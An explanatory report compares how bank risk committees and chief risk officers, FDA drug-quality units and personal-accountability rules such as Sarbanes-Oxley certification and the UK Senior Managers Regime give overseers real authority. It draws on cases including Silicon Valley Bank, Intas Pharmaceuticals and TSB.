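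A risk committee might be useful even if it does not reduce risk. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2022) argues that the committee's main job is to make sure the board can trust the information it gets about risk. If a bank mostly makes ordinary loans, the directors can judge it from its accounts, which the audit committee already checks. A bank that trades complicated derivatives needs forward-looking estimates of what it might lose, and judging whether those are reliable takes time and specialist knowledge that the full board mostly lacks.

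On this theory, directors who trust the risk estimates more may sensibly take more risk, for instance by entering a profitable market they had avoided because they could not tell how dangerous it was. A good committee could lead one bank to take more risk and another to take less, with little change in the average risk across banks.

The theory also predicts that large, complex banks would set up risk committees without being told to, and many did. In the sample that Stulz and colleagues used, 24 of the 61 banks above $10 billion had one in 2006. By the time the Act passed, 38 of the 52 such banks in the 2019 study had one. Risk committees also spread to banks outside the mandate, and by 2018 more than half of those below $10 billion had one. Some of the banks that the law required to create a committee might therefore have done so anyway.

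The published version of *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* separates banks that created a risk committee before 2010 from those that did so later. The later group, which Stulz and colleagues treat as compelled to create one, did not become less risky. The earlier group lost less on its worst days, although its share prices were more volatile overall. Within that group, banks whose committees had more risk expertise had fewer bad loans and earned better returns for the risk they took.

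Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 14 bank risk committees in 2017. The chairs described regular contact with the CRO, often without the chief executive present, and good working relationships. They were clear that their job was to oversee risk and management's was to manage it. They rated how often they disagreed with management about risk policy at an average of 1.7, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. The low average could mean that managers bring sensible policies to the committee, or that the committee seldom challenges them.

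The chairs also said that regulatory matters took up about half of their meeting time, much of it spent preparing for inspections or dealing with the last one. Showing a supervisor that the committee works leaves less time for examining risks such as the mortgage bonds, although the two tasks presumably overlap somewhat.

These chairs were describing their own work, as were the audit committee members who spoke well of their own monitoring. Three of the four researchers also disclosed links to the industry. One chaired a bank's board, another consulted for financial institutions, and a third had worked in banking as a governance consultant and expert witness. The interviews are still good evidence that at least some committees actively seek information, but they cannot show that the committees changed many decisions.

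### Why volunteers can look safer

The best-known evidence that risk management works comes from the years before the mandate. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) studied American bank holding companies from 1994 to 2009. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, the study combined six facts about each bank's risk officer and the board committee responsible for risk into an index of the risk function's strength. Banks that scored higher took less risk, measured mainly by how much their shares lost on the worst 5% of trading days.

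This does not necessarily contradict the finding that compulsory committees and CROs made no difference, mainly because the banks in the earlier study chose how strong to make their risk functions.

A bank whose directors are worried about mortgage losses might hire a forceful chief risk officer (CRO), listen to the CRO and order the traders to hold fewer mortgage bonds. The directors' worry would then explain both the bank's strong risk function and its low risk. If the law required a CRO at a second bank, where the directors think mortgages are perfectly safe, hiring one would not make those directors worried. A researcher would find that strong risk functions go with lower risk among banks that chose them, but that forcing one on the second bank changed little.

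Ellul and Yerramilli knew about this problem and tried to isolate the effect of the risk function. They used changes at similar banks to predict changes in each bank's risk function, and they controlled for the bank's past risk. These precautions are reasonable, but they depend on the assumption that a trend among similar banks affects a bank's risk only through its risk function. That assumption may not hold, because similar banks tend to face the same markets at the same time.

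The two studies also measure different things. By Ellul and Yerramilli's broad definitions, every bank in their sample had a committee responsible for risk in every year, and every bank had a CRO by 2008. They therefore compared strong risk functions with weak ones. The later study compared banks that gained a committee or a CRO with banks that already had them. A strong risk function might make a bank safer, but a law that only requires a bank to have a committee or a CRO does not make the function strong.

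The best design for a mandate depends on which of these explanations is right. If cautious directors were responsible for the lower risk, giving a compulsory CRO more power may achieve little, because a reluctant board will find a way around it. If the strength of the risk function was responsible, a law could do better by adding a veto or by protecting the CRO from dismissal. The evidence does not settle this, since Regulation YY did not give any bank's CRO a veto that could be tested. Voluntary committees did better when they had more expertise, which gives a little support to the second explanation, but those banks also chose their experts, so cautious directors could explain that result too.

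LeBow's summary also raises the possibility that the banks with the most to gain from these functions already had them by 2010. The mandate would then have mainly affected banks with little use for them. Stulz and colleagues make a similar argument about committees.

### Could a risk officer make a bank bolder?

More worryingly, appointing a CRO may encourage some of the behaviour it is supposed to restrain. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) examined banks' use of derivatives between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and a bank can use it to insure against a loss or to place a bet. The study found that banks used risky derivatives more after hiring a CRO.

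They attribute this to moral licensing, in which someone who has just done something responsible may feel freer to do something less responsible. After a bank does the responsible thing by hiring a risk expert, its traders and executives may police themselves less. This is close to the danger that engineers will take less care once a separate testing team makes the final decision, except that the CRO may not even have that authority.

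The CRO's training might have the same effect. Wishnick, citing the same research, describes risk management as a young profession that came to focus on taking the best risks for shareholders. A CRO with that background may see the job as finding safe ways to earn more from the trading desk, and would have little reason to object when the desk grows.

There are good reasons for caution about this result. A bank that planned to expand its derivatives business would have reason to hire a CRO first, and the plan would then have caused both the appointment and the trading. A derivative that looks risky on its own may also offset another risk the bank already has. Moral licensing and several other explanations fit a rise in trading equally well, because the rise is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

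The study period ends in the year Dodd-Frank passed, so these banks had hired a CRO without the Fed's rule requiring it. Balasubramanyan and colleagues used derivatives trading as one measure of risk. It rose more at the four banks that later had to appoint a CRO than at the comparison banks, but the difference was too uncertain to mean much. The finding gives regulators reason to watch a bank's trading after it appoints a CRO, but it does not show that the 2014 rule made banks more reckless.

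### Silicon Valley Bank

All of these requirements were in force when Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023. Its parent company was large enough to need both a risk committee and a CRO.

SVB took deposits from technology companies at very low interest rates and put much of the money into government bonds that paid slightly more. The government was almost certain to repay the bonds, but they locked in low rates for years. When the Fed began raising rates to fight inflation, depositors wanted more interest than the bonds could cover. Banks and their supervisors have known about this danger for decades. It caused much of the trouble in the savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s.

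Drawing on the Fed's April 2023 review, Wishnick finds that SVB's risk committee had plenty of experts and did plenty of monitoring in the bank's last year. But it tolerated breaches of important internal limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. The procedures in Regulation YY are supposed to bring such breaches to the directors' attention, but SVB's directors let the risk grow even though they knew enough to act.

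SVB also had no chief risk officer (CRO) for much of 2022, while interest rates were rising. Regulation YY requires a bank to appoint a CRO, but it sets no deadline for replacing one who leaves and does not require the bank to stop taking on new risk while the post is vacant. SVB could keep holding and buying bonds because its trades did not need the CRO's approval, whereas a drug factory with no one to approve its batches would have to stop shipping them.

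Filling the vacant CRO post might not have prevented the failure, because the CRO would have had to report to a committee that was already tolerating breaches. A forceful CRO might have persuaded the directors to sell some bonds or buy protection against higher rates, but one with less influence would only have issued another warning. The case is better evidence of how little Regulation YY requires than of what a good CRO could have achieved.

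Besides warning a bank, the Fed can take enforcement action against it or an individual director for breaking Regulation YY or for any "unsafe or unsound practice". According to Wishnick, the Fed kept to friendlier forms of supervision before SVB failed and brought no enforcement action against the bank or its directors over the risk committee's oversight. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund about $16.1 billion. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the fund, has since sued over the bank's collapse, alleging negligence and breaches of duty under state law.

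The Fed was somewhat firmer with Credit Suisse, whose American operations came under the parallel rules for foreign banks in the Code of Federal Regulations. In 2021 Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion on its dealings with one family's investment firm, after failing to correct breaches of its own risk limits. The Fed imposed penalties in July 2023 and explicitly tied the board's duties to the safety of the American business. By then Credit Suisse had collapsed and UBS had taken it over, so UBS's shareholders bore the cost. The order did not penalise anyone who had been responsible for overseeing the risk.

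## Drug manufacturing: the quality unit that can reject a batch

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires every maker of finished drugs to have a quality unit, the part of the company that checks whether medicines meet their standards. A factory cannot lawfully ship a batch until this unit has approved it, a veto that Regulation YY does not give a bank's chief risk officer.

The requirement is in section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The current text, eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, gives the unit the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, labels, half-finished material and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. It can review production records to make sure that any errors were fully investigated.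 The unit must have access to adequate laboratories, and the company must put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them.

FDA issued its first manufacturing rules in 1963 and made major revisions in 1971 and 1978, according to the Federal Register (1996). Section 211.22 comes from the 1978 revision, which took effect in March 1979.

### One batch, step by step

Suppose a factory makes a million tablets of a blood pressure drug. The drug must pass a written list of tests, called its specification. One test requires the tablets to contain between 95% and 105% of the dose on the label. The company's scientists may have proposed those limits, but the quality unit approved them before production began.

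Production staff make the tablets and record each step. The batch then waits in a warehouse while the laboratory tests a sample. The result is 93%, which the industry calls "out of specification".

If the quality unit finds conclusive evidence that the laboratory made a mistake, such as weighing the sample wrongly, it can set the result aside and order a new test. Otherwise it must look for a cause in the factory. FDA told an Indian manufacturer in *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023) that a merely possible laboratory error is not enough to end the investigation.

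The head of production wants to ship the batch because a wholesaler is waiting, the shortfall will probably harm nobody, and a second sample has passed at 96%. But if a passing test could cancel a failing one without explanation, the company could keep testing until it got the number it wanted. So the two sides have to argue about why the first result was low. The quality unit finds that a mixer stopped for ten minutes, which left some tablets with less of the drug than others.

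Part 211 of the regulations requires the company to reject a drug that fails its specification, so the quality unit has little choice but to reject the batch. It cannot waive the limits as a favour to production. It must also find out whether the same fault affected other batches, including any already on sale.

When FDA issued the rule in *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, it explained that "reject" means only that the material is not acceptable as it is. The company may rework it, find another use for it, return it to a supplier or destroy it. The head of production can therefore propose grinding up the rejected tablets and mixing them again, and the quality unit can approve the new batch if it passes.

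### Why the decision binds

The head of production cannot get around the rejection by asking the chief executive for permission to ship. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a drug counts as adulterated if the company did not follow current good manufacturing practice, which includes section 211.22, when making it. FDA noted in 1978 that this applies even if the drug is not contaminated. If the chief executive overruled the quality unit and shipped the tablets, they would be legally adulterated even if every one of them was sound.

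Under this definition, FDA does not have to prove harm. Proving that a slightly weak tablet caused a particular patient's stroke, for example, would be nearly impossible. FDA also argued that the rules protect competition, because no manufacturer can undercut its rivals by skipping the steps that prevent adulteration.

Courts impose the heaviest penalties. They can order the drugs seized, forbid the company to continue, or convict the company and, in some cases, individual executives of a crime.

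The chief executive still has some power over the quality unit. Section 211.22 does not specify who appoints the head of quality, sets that person's pay or can dismiss them. A chief executive who cannot approve a batch can therefore try to replace the head of quality with someone who will approve it. In this respect the head of quality is no better protected than a bank's chief risk officer.

### Separate authority without a separate department

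The draft of the 1978 rules drew about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. One commenter worried that a company could create a conflict of interest by putting its quality unit under another department, even production. Others complained that the rule would interfere with management's right to organise the company as it saw fit.

FDA gave both sides much the same answer. The rule gave the quality unit final responsibility for certain decisions and did not subordinate its authority to anyone else's. The company could decide the rest of its structure, including the unit's name. In a very small company, one person could be the whole unit. FDA thus required separate authority but not a separate department. A company could arguably comply even if its head of quality reported to the head of production on every other matter, including pay.

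FDA also accepted that engineers and research scientists often know more about their own subjects than the quality unit does. It changed the draft so that the unit would "be responsible for" quality control instead of "perform" all of it. An engineer can design the mixing process, and the quality unit must then make sure the design is appropriate and the factory follows it. Production staff can make minor adjustments to equipment without asking each time, as long as the unit has reviewed the procedure for making them. So the people who make the drug still manage most of the risk, much as the three lines model recommends.

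Some commenters feared that constant checking would demoralise workers. FDA replied that people make mistakes in any task that involves judgment, and that an unnoticed error in a laboratory calculation could lead a company to release a bad drug. FDA defended the checks mainly as protection against honest mistakes, and they work less well when the checkers are dishonest.

By the IIA's reasoning, someone should check the quality unit too. An FDA employee proposed requiring companies to audit themselves. FDA saw merit in the idea but declined, partly because nobody had yet worked out what a good audit programme should contain. FDA inspectors were therefore the main independent check on the quality unit under the 1978 rules.

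More recent rules for medical gases, such as hospital oxygen, repeat section 211.22 almost word for word, with one addition. eCFR's *Responsibilities of quality unit* lets quality staff at a gas company do other jobs only if those jobs are kept separate from their quality work and do not make it subordinate to another unit. This is closer to what the worried commenter wanted, but it applies only to gases.

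The European Union relies on a named individual. Under Directive 2001/83/EC, a drug manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who must certify in a register that each batch meets the legal requirements before the company releases it. The directive specifies the scientific training and practical experience this person needs. FDA had received a similar suggestion from a commenter and replied that approval by the quality unit was enough and that management should decide which individuals did what.

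Someone who has to sign for every batch has a strong personal reason to refuse a doubtful one, and an inspector knows whom to question. But one person may be easier to pressure than a department. Both the Qualified Person and an American quality unit depend on records that other people write, so either could approve a bad batch in good faith if the laboratory had hidden a failing test.

### Inspections, warning letters and import bans

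After inspecting a factory, FDA's investigators give the company a Form 483, which lists what they think is wrong. FDA has not yet made a final decision at this point, and the company can reply with explanations and promises. If the problems are serious, FDA may send a warning letter, which usually gives the company 15 working days to respond. FDA can also withhold approval of new drugs from the factory.

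FDA can issue an import alert for a foreign factory, which lets its staff detain the factory's products at the border without examining them. It can also ask the Department of Justice to take a company to court. These cases sometimes end in a consent decree, a court order whose terms the company has accepted. A company that breaks those terms can face further penalties.

Each year, FDA publishes a spreadsheet of how often its forms cite each requirement. The figures below are for fiscal years, which end on 30 September. The 2024 figures come from a talk by FDA investigator Simone Pitts, described in *FDA official details top GMP violations cited in inspection reports* (Eglovitch, 2026). The 2025 figures come from GMP Insiders' *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*.

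| What the company failed to do | Citations in 2024 | Citations in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the quality unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing and follow them, 211.22(d) | 184 | 243 |
| Investigate discrepancies and failures properly, 211.192 | 116 | 164 |
| Have adequate written production procedures, 211.100(a) | 109 | 162 |
| Use scientifically sound laboratory controls, 211.160(b) | 109 | 121 |

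Faults in the quality unit's procedures were the most common citation in both years. They were also the most common in 2021, with 80 citations, according to GMP Publishing's *FDA*. FDA carried out few inspections that year, and *FDA 483s due to Deficiencies in the Stability Program* gives a total of only 215 Form 483s for drugs, so more than a third of them probably included this citation. In 2024 FDA made 989 drug quality inspections, according to The FDA Group, a consultancy. If that year's citation count covers roughly the same inspections, almost one in five found faults in these procedures.

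Citations of 211.22(d) rose by 32% between 2024 and 2025, but citations for poor investigations rose by 41% and those for production procedures by 49%, so the increase does not show that quality units in particular got worse. The number of drug inspections barely changed, according to Reed Smith's *FDA inspections in 2025*, while warning letters about drugs rose from 167 to 249. FDA may have become stricter, or it may have picked worse factories to inspect.

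FDA chooses factories for routine inspection according to risk, so those it visits are not a random sample of the industry. The spreadsheets also leave out forms that investigators prepared by hand, as FDA's *Inspection Observations* explains. The counts still show that a fair share of the factories FDA inspects have trouble with this requirement, year after year.

Many of these failures must be fairly mild. In The FDA Group's 2024 figures, 93% of sites had passed their most recent inspection or needed only voluntary corrections. The figure was 98% in Europe and 87% in India. The same citation can cover both a procedure that somebody forgot to update and a laboratory that shreds its test results.

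The counts are much less useful for finding out who wins arguments inside a company. If a quality unit rejects a batch and production gives in, an inspector has nothing to cite. A factory where the unit never dares to reject anything could also look fine if its paperwork is in order. Researchers also cannot compare similar factories with and without a quality unit, because every drug maker must have one.

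Warning letters offer slightly more direct evidence of how much power quality units have. Bioprocess Online (2025) counted 54 citations in that year's letters for problems such as a quality unit without adequate authority or clearly defined responsibilities. Recalls also offer some evidence, since many presumably involve a batch that a quality unit approved. FDA's *Office of Compliance Annual Report 2025* reports 321 drug recall events for the year. But a recall may result from a fault that no reasonable test would have caught, and the total does not show how often anyone in the company had objected.

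### The Intas plant

When FDA investigators arrived at Intas Pharmaceuticals' plant near Ahmedabad in western India on 22 November 2022, the plant had a quality unit with laboratories, managers and written procedures. It made tablets and injections for the American market, including the cancer drugs cisplatin and carboplatin.

That day, according to the FDA's inspection form (2022), the investigators found that staff from the quality control laboratory, production and engineering had been tearing up original records. A truck about 150 metres from the plant was full of bags of shredded and torn documents. The investigators pieced some of the scraps together with help from Intas employees. They concluded that a senior quality control officer had weighed samples from the same batches several times within about 45 minutes to hide discrepancies in the tests.

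An analyst had also poured acetic acid into a bin of weighing slips. A colleague told the laboratory's managers on the first day of the inspection, but the company did not start investigating for another six days, even though FDA's investigators were on site.

Some of the electronic results were also unreliable. Analysts could adjust how the software measured an impurity, and the reviewers looked only at the final version. In one case, the original result would have triggered an investigation. An analyst changed the settings, which lowered the result, and Intas used the new result to support a longer shelf life for the drug.

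FDA's July 2023 warning letter adds that the laboratories had aborted hundreds of test runs since January 2020 and that Intas had thrown out failing results without a good scientific reason. In one investigation, the laboratory suggested that something had contaminated its samples while an analyst was preparing them. The quality assurance department accepted this, although nobody had explained why the same analyst's other samples were unaffected. The quality staff at Intas were themselves supplying the kind of excuse for ignoring a failing test that the head of production wanted in the blood pressure tablet example.

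The letter mentions that Intas had rejected a batch of an injection for the American market because it contained too much of an impurity, so the quality unit evidently could reject batches, at least some of the time. But that power was of little use when the laboratory had already discarded or altered the result that would have led to a rejection.

FDA concluded that the quality unit was "not enabled to exercise proper authority and/or has insufficiently implemented its responsibilities". The "and/or" leaves open whether senior managers had held the unit back or the unit had failed on its own. Quality control staff helped destroy the records, so the problem went beyond production overruling a conscientious quality unit. FDA also blamed the company's executives, because it had found similar problems at the plant in May 2019 and Intas had promised specific remedies.

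Intas, which had been a major supplier of cisplatin to the United States, stopped production after the inspection, and the drug ran short in 2023. BioSpace's *Cancer Drug Manufacturer Intas Slapped with FDA Warning Letter* described cisplatin and carboplatin as critically scarce.

On 1 June 2023 FDA put the plant on an import alert. The letter that FDA (2023) sent the next day exempted the two cancer drugs, along with 23 other products that patients needed and that might otherwise run short, although BioSpace reported that the alert covered the cancer drugs. The letter also exempted amitriptyline, an antidepressant. An Intas analyst had admitted to weighing samples of the tablets repeatedly without reporting all the results.

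As conditions of the exemption, an independent reviewer had to examine the records and certify each batch, and an independent laboratory had to test in triplicate the batches Intas had already made. For later batches, the reviewer could finish up to 45 days after Intas released them, so patients might take a drug before the outside review was finished. This was probably still better than having no cisplatin at all. FDA therefore finds it hard to impose its strongest sanction on a factory that makes a scarce drug, and delisting has much the same problem.

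FDA's *Warning Letter* to Intas about a neighbouring plant, which investigators visited in May 2023, began with the same failure of the quality unit. Since 2021, staff there had been altering the number of defects they recorded to keep batches within the rejection limits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again warns drug facility where workers poured acid on quality data*.

FDA inspected a third Intas plant, at Dehradun in northern India, in September 2025. *Warning Letter 320-26-57* (2026) describes how a quality assurance employee asked a software supplier to change batch records without leaving a trace in the system's log. One change replaced the identification number of the worker who had dispensed a material. Intas replied that it had only been correcting inaccuracies. That may be true, but an inspector cannot check it without a record of the changes. FDA asked Intas, as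 it had in 2023, for a plan to give the quality unit the authority and resources to do its job.

### What the unit's authority depends on

The law makes the quality unit's decision binding, but the unit also gets help from the way drug factories work, most of all from the written specification. Because the company set the limit at 95% before it made the tablets, the head of quality does not have to persuade anyone that 93% is too low. Without the limit, the two managers would have to argue about how weak a tablet can safely be, and the more senior or more stubborn one might win. A testing team at an AI developer may have no such limit to cite. Even with a specification, a batch can pass every test and still contain a contaminant that nobody thought to look for.

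The timing of the decision also helps, because each batch of tablets stays in the warehouse until the quality unit approves it, even if the unit is slow or undecided. Silicon Valley Bank had no such decision point, because its risk built up gradually in bonds it already held. Rejecting a batch also costs less than closing a line of business, so a head of quality can reject one batch in fifty and still have a working relationship with the head of production.

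Both supports were in place at Intas. The drugs had specifications, and the company could not lawfully release a batch without approval. The problem was the records. An honest reviewer who sees only the tests that passed will approve the batch, and may never know there was a reason to question it.

Finally, the prospect of an FDA inspection strengthens the quality unit's position. A head of quality pressed to approve a doubtful batch can point out that FDA may read the file, and this argument is much stronger if FDA inspects often and carefully. The agency made over 1,300 drug quality inspections in 2019 and 989 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*.

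A short visit may miss problems. Pitts said that everyone behaves well when investigators first arrive but then forgets and goes back to normal, so investigators stay and watch for a long time. What they find also depends partly on luck. Intas employees told investigators that the torn paper in the truck and the scrap areas dated from 21 and 22 November, so it might have been gone if FDA had arrived a few days later.

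## Personal accountability: rules that make a named executive answer for a risk

A drug maker's quality unit can reject a batch, but section 211.22 does not make any particular person answer for a bad one that gets through. Some other laws let a company divide the work as it likes but require a named executive to answer for the result. Supporters expect an executive who could be fined or imprisoned to insist on enough control to prevent problems. Critics think these laws may only give the company a convenient person to blame.

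### Signing the accounts: sections 302 and 906

Section 301 of Sarbanes-Oxley moved a decision from managers to the audit committee. Sections 302 and 906 leave decisions with managers but require the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports.

Under section 302, both executives certify that they have read the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material untruth. They also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls and have recently evaluated them. The SEC can bring a civil case over a false certificate.

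Section 906 requires another certificate, backed by criminal law. The Federalist Society's *Memorandum Concerning Criminal Penalties of Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Statute* explains that the two executives must state that the report "fairly presents, in all material respects" the company's financial condition. An executive who signs knowing that this is untrue faces up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for signing "willfully". The maximum fine for the willful offence is $5 million under the United States Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021).

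Biden (2003), in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, put a Justice Department letter on the Senate record to counter the idea that executives could escape liability by not signing the certificate. The letter confirmed his view that prosecutors could use existing criminal law against executives who failed to file it.

The main defence is ignorance, since a CFO who honestly believed the figures were correct has not committed the crime. That is fair, but it gives executives a reason not to ask awkward questions, as section 404 may also do. Section 302 limits the defence somewhat, because it requires executives to certify that they have evaluated the controls, which they cannot truthfully do if they never looked at them.

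Prosecutors have seldom used section 906. In the best-known case, they charged Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, after five of its former CFOs pleaded guilty to taking part in an accounting fraud. Scrushy's lawyers argued that subordinates had deceived him, and the jury acquitted him in 2005.

### The responsible corporate officer: *United States v. Park*

Executives can be convicted of violating the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the statute behind the drug manufacturing rules, even if they didn't know about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the US Supreme Court upheld a jury's conviction of John Park, president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. FDA inspectors had found rodents in Acme's Baltimore warehouse, and found them again after warning the company. Park said he had left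 sanitation to subordinates he trusted.

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors must show that a violation occurred and that the executive's position carried the authority to prevent or correct it, but not that the executive knew about it. The headnotes to the opinion, in a copy published by FDA, describe a duty to look for violations and fix them, but "primarily" to put measures in place to prevent them. The doctrine goes back to *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), a case about adulterated and misbranded drugs in which the US Supreme Court held that a jury could find an officer guilty without finding the company guilty.

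In the earlier example of the weak blood pressure tablets, the head of production might ship the rejected batch without telling the chief executive. Prosecutors could still charge the chief executive for having no system to prevent this. The chief executive's defence would be that they were "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. Once they offer evidence of this, prosecutors must prove otherwise.

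Prosecutors use the doctrine only occasionally, and its penalties can be mild. Park was fined $50 on each of five counts. But in 2015, two executives of an Iowa egg producer received three-month prison sentences over eggs contaminated with salmonella.

The *Park* doctrine applies to people who already have authority over a risk and does not assign that authority to anyone. This protects junior employees from being made scapegoats, but it may encourage some executives to distance themselves from a risk. A vice president who fears prosecution might prefer an organisation chart that makes somebody else responsible for sanitation. Such a chart would not help the company's president much, since Park was a president and was convicted even though he had delegated sanitation to subordinates.

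### The UK Senior Managers Regime

Since 2016, the Senior Managers Regime has required British banks to write down in advance who answers for what, whereas in a *Park* case prosecutors work out afterwards who had the power to prevent a violation. The regime was part of the response to the financial crisis. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, runs it with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

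The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains how a bank should divide up responsibility. The bank must have three different people as chief executive, finance chief and chair, and the PRA must approve each of them. Larger banks usually need other approved senior managers, such as a chief risk officer. The PRA's rules list 30 "prescribed responsibilities", including the bank's capital and outsourcing, and the bank must assign a senior manager to each one that applies to it. For the smallest banks, only nine apply.

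Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which describes what they answer for. The PRA suggests no more than 300 words on each responsibility and objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. The bank must also keep a management responsibilities map, a single document that shows how the statements, reporting lines and committees fit together. A reader should be able to use the map to spot any risk that no manager is responsible for.

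Two managers may share a prescribed responsibility, but each answers for all of it. This prevents the finance chief and the CRO from each claiming that a misleading report was the other's responsibility. The rules also limit vacancies. When a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, a stand-in can take over, and since April 2026 the FCA (2026) has given firms 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Regulation YY set no such deadline for Silicon Valley Bank.

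Under the "duty of responsibility", the PRA can discipline a senior manager if the bank broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity involved, and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The breach does not have to be serious, but the PRA must think action is appropriate in the circumstances. The PRA bears the burden of proof and says it will judge managers by the circumstances at the time, not with hindsight.

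A manager's main defence is therefore to have taken reasonable steps. These can include checking how subordinates handle delegated work, questioning the information they provide, raising problems with the board and making sure the area has adequate resources. The PRA may look for evidence of these steps in minutes, emails and telephone recordings, so a careful manager keeps good records.

### The TSB case

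The case of Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB Bank, shows how regulators apply the test of reasonable steps. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' data to a new computer platform built by SABIS, a technology company owned by TSB's parent. The data arrived intact, but the platform failed immediately, which disrupted every branch and a significant proportion of the bank's 5.2 million customers. TSB did not return to normal until December. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank paid £32.7 million in redress, and the two regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022.

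Abarca was responsible for TSB's compliance with the outsourcing rules and had assured the board that SABIS was ready. SABIS had relied on its own suppliers' confirmations, some of which came with caveats. Stephenson Harwood's *First SMCR enforcement decision for failure to take "reasonable steps"* explains that Abarca relied on these confirmations without checking whether SABIS had examined them critically. His assurance to the board mentioned SABIS's confirmation in a single paragraph, and the board's papers did not include the confirmation itself.

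In April 2023 the PRA fined Abarca £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled. It acted under a conduct rule that, as Norton Rose Fulbright explains, requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with regulation. The rule is separate from the duty of responsibility, which also depends on whether a manager took reasonable steps.

The PRA mostly faulted Abarca for not doing things he had the power to do. He could have questioned SABIS harder or told the board that he was not yet sure, and neither required a veto over the launch, although it may be awkward to press a supplier owned by your employer's parent company.

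This was the first decision about a failure to take reasonable steps, seven years after the regime began. Regulators had fined Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, in 2018, but for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2022, managers therefore had no example of a fine for poor oversight to help them judge their own risk. The small number of cases could mean that the threat of punishment makes managers careful, or that regulators find these cases hard to prove.

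### Fewer checks in 2025 and 2026

The Treasury and the two regulators want to halve the burden of the wider regime, which also covers staff below the senior managers. They consulted on changes in July 2025, and the first new rules took effect in April 2026. A bank now has up to six months after a significant change to send the PRA a new statement or map. It should update its own records sooner, but the PRA may have an old map in the meantime.

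HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) sets out more extensive plans to repeal the detailed statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators write their own. Banks could also appoint some senior managers by notifying the regulator instead of waiting for its approval. These changes need legislation, and the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026) page showed the bill in the House of Commons in late November.

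In October the regulators proposed using the new freedom to end the requirement that employers formally certify every year that about 139,000 less senior people are fit for their jobs. The FCA estimates that its proposals would save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). The FCA also acknowledges that regulators could have less information and fewer ways to prevent problems. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raise a similar concern about replacing approval with notification.

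Senior managers whom a bank appoints by notification would still be subject to the duty of responsibility. The reforms remove some checks before an appointment and rely more on the threat of punishment afterwards. That threat will be less convincing if regulators rarely punish anyone.

### New York's cybersecurity officer

New York's Department of Financial Services has used a similar approach for cybersecurity since 2017. Its rule, 23 NYCRR 500, applies to banks, insurers and other companies it licenses. Each must name a qualified chief information security officer (CISO) to run its cybersecurity programme and report to the board in writing at least once a year. The CISO can work for an outside contractor, but the company remains responsible for complying. New York's AI law once included a looser clause about naming "senior personnel".

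Every April, the company must certify that it materially complied with the rule during the previous year. If it cannot, it must admit this, list the requirements it missed and give a timetable for meeting them. Since the department amended the rule in 2023, both the company's highest-ranking executive and the CISO have had to sign.

Suppose the CISO of an insurer asks for $5 million to replace an old system that lacks a required protection, and the CFO refuses. The CISO cannot overrule the CFO, but can refuse to sign the certificate in April, which leaves the chief executive to explain the gap to the regulator. The chief executive may then approve the $5 million, or may look for a CISO who will sign the next year. The 2023 amendments also require the board to confirm that management has provided sufficient resources, so the CISO can take the request to the board as well.

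A company violates the rule if it fails to meet a requirement or falsely certifies compliance. Having taken reasonable steps is not a general defence, but a company needs only "material" compliance to certify, and the department must consider its good faith when setting a penalty. The department has regularly brought cases, mainly against companies. In 2021, for example, National Securities Corporation agreed to pay $3 million over security failures and a false certification. A CISO who wrongly certifies compliance may therefore be at greater risk of punishment by their employer than by the department.

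### Does liability bring authority?

There is a good argument that making an executive personally accountable for a risk should give them more control over it. Someone who can lose their savings or career over a risk has a strong reason to demand that control, and the company has a reason to agree, since otherwise nobody sensible would take the job. The UK's reasonable steps test gives the manager more leverage. A chief risk officer who needs ten more analysts can point out that the Prudential Regulation Authority expects senior managers to resource their areas adequately, and can ask the chief executive to put a refusal in writing.

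The UK regime also makes the chair of the board's risk committee personally accountable for safeguarding the independence of the risk function, including the CRO. A chair who let the chief executive sideline the CRO might have to explain this to the PRA. Regulation YY does not make the chairs of American risk committees personally accountable in this way.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA)'s *CP18/25* (2025) says the regime is "widely regarded" as having made financial firms safer, and that several other countries have copied it. But the PRA runs the regime, and a good reputation among regulators doesn't measure how much power chief risk officers have.

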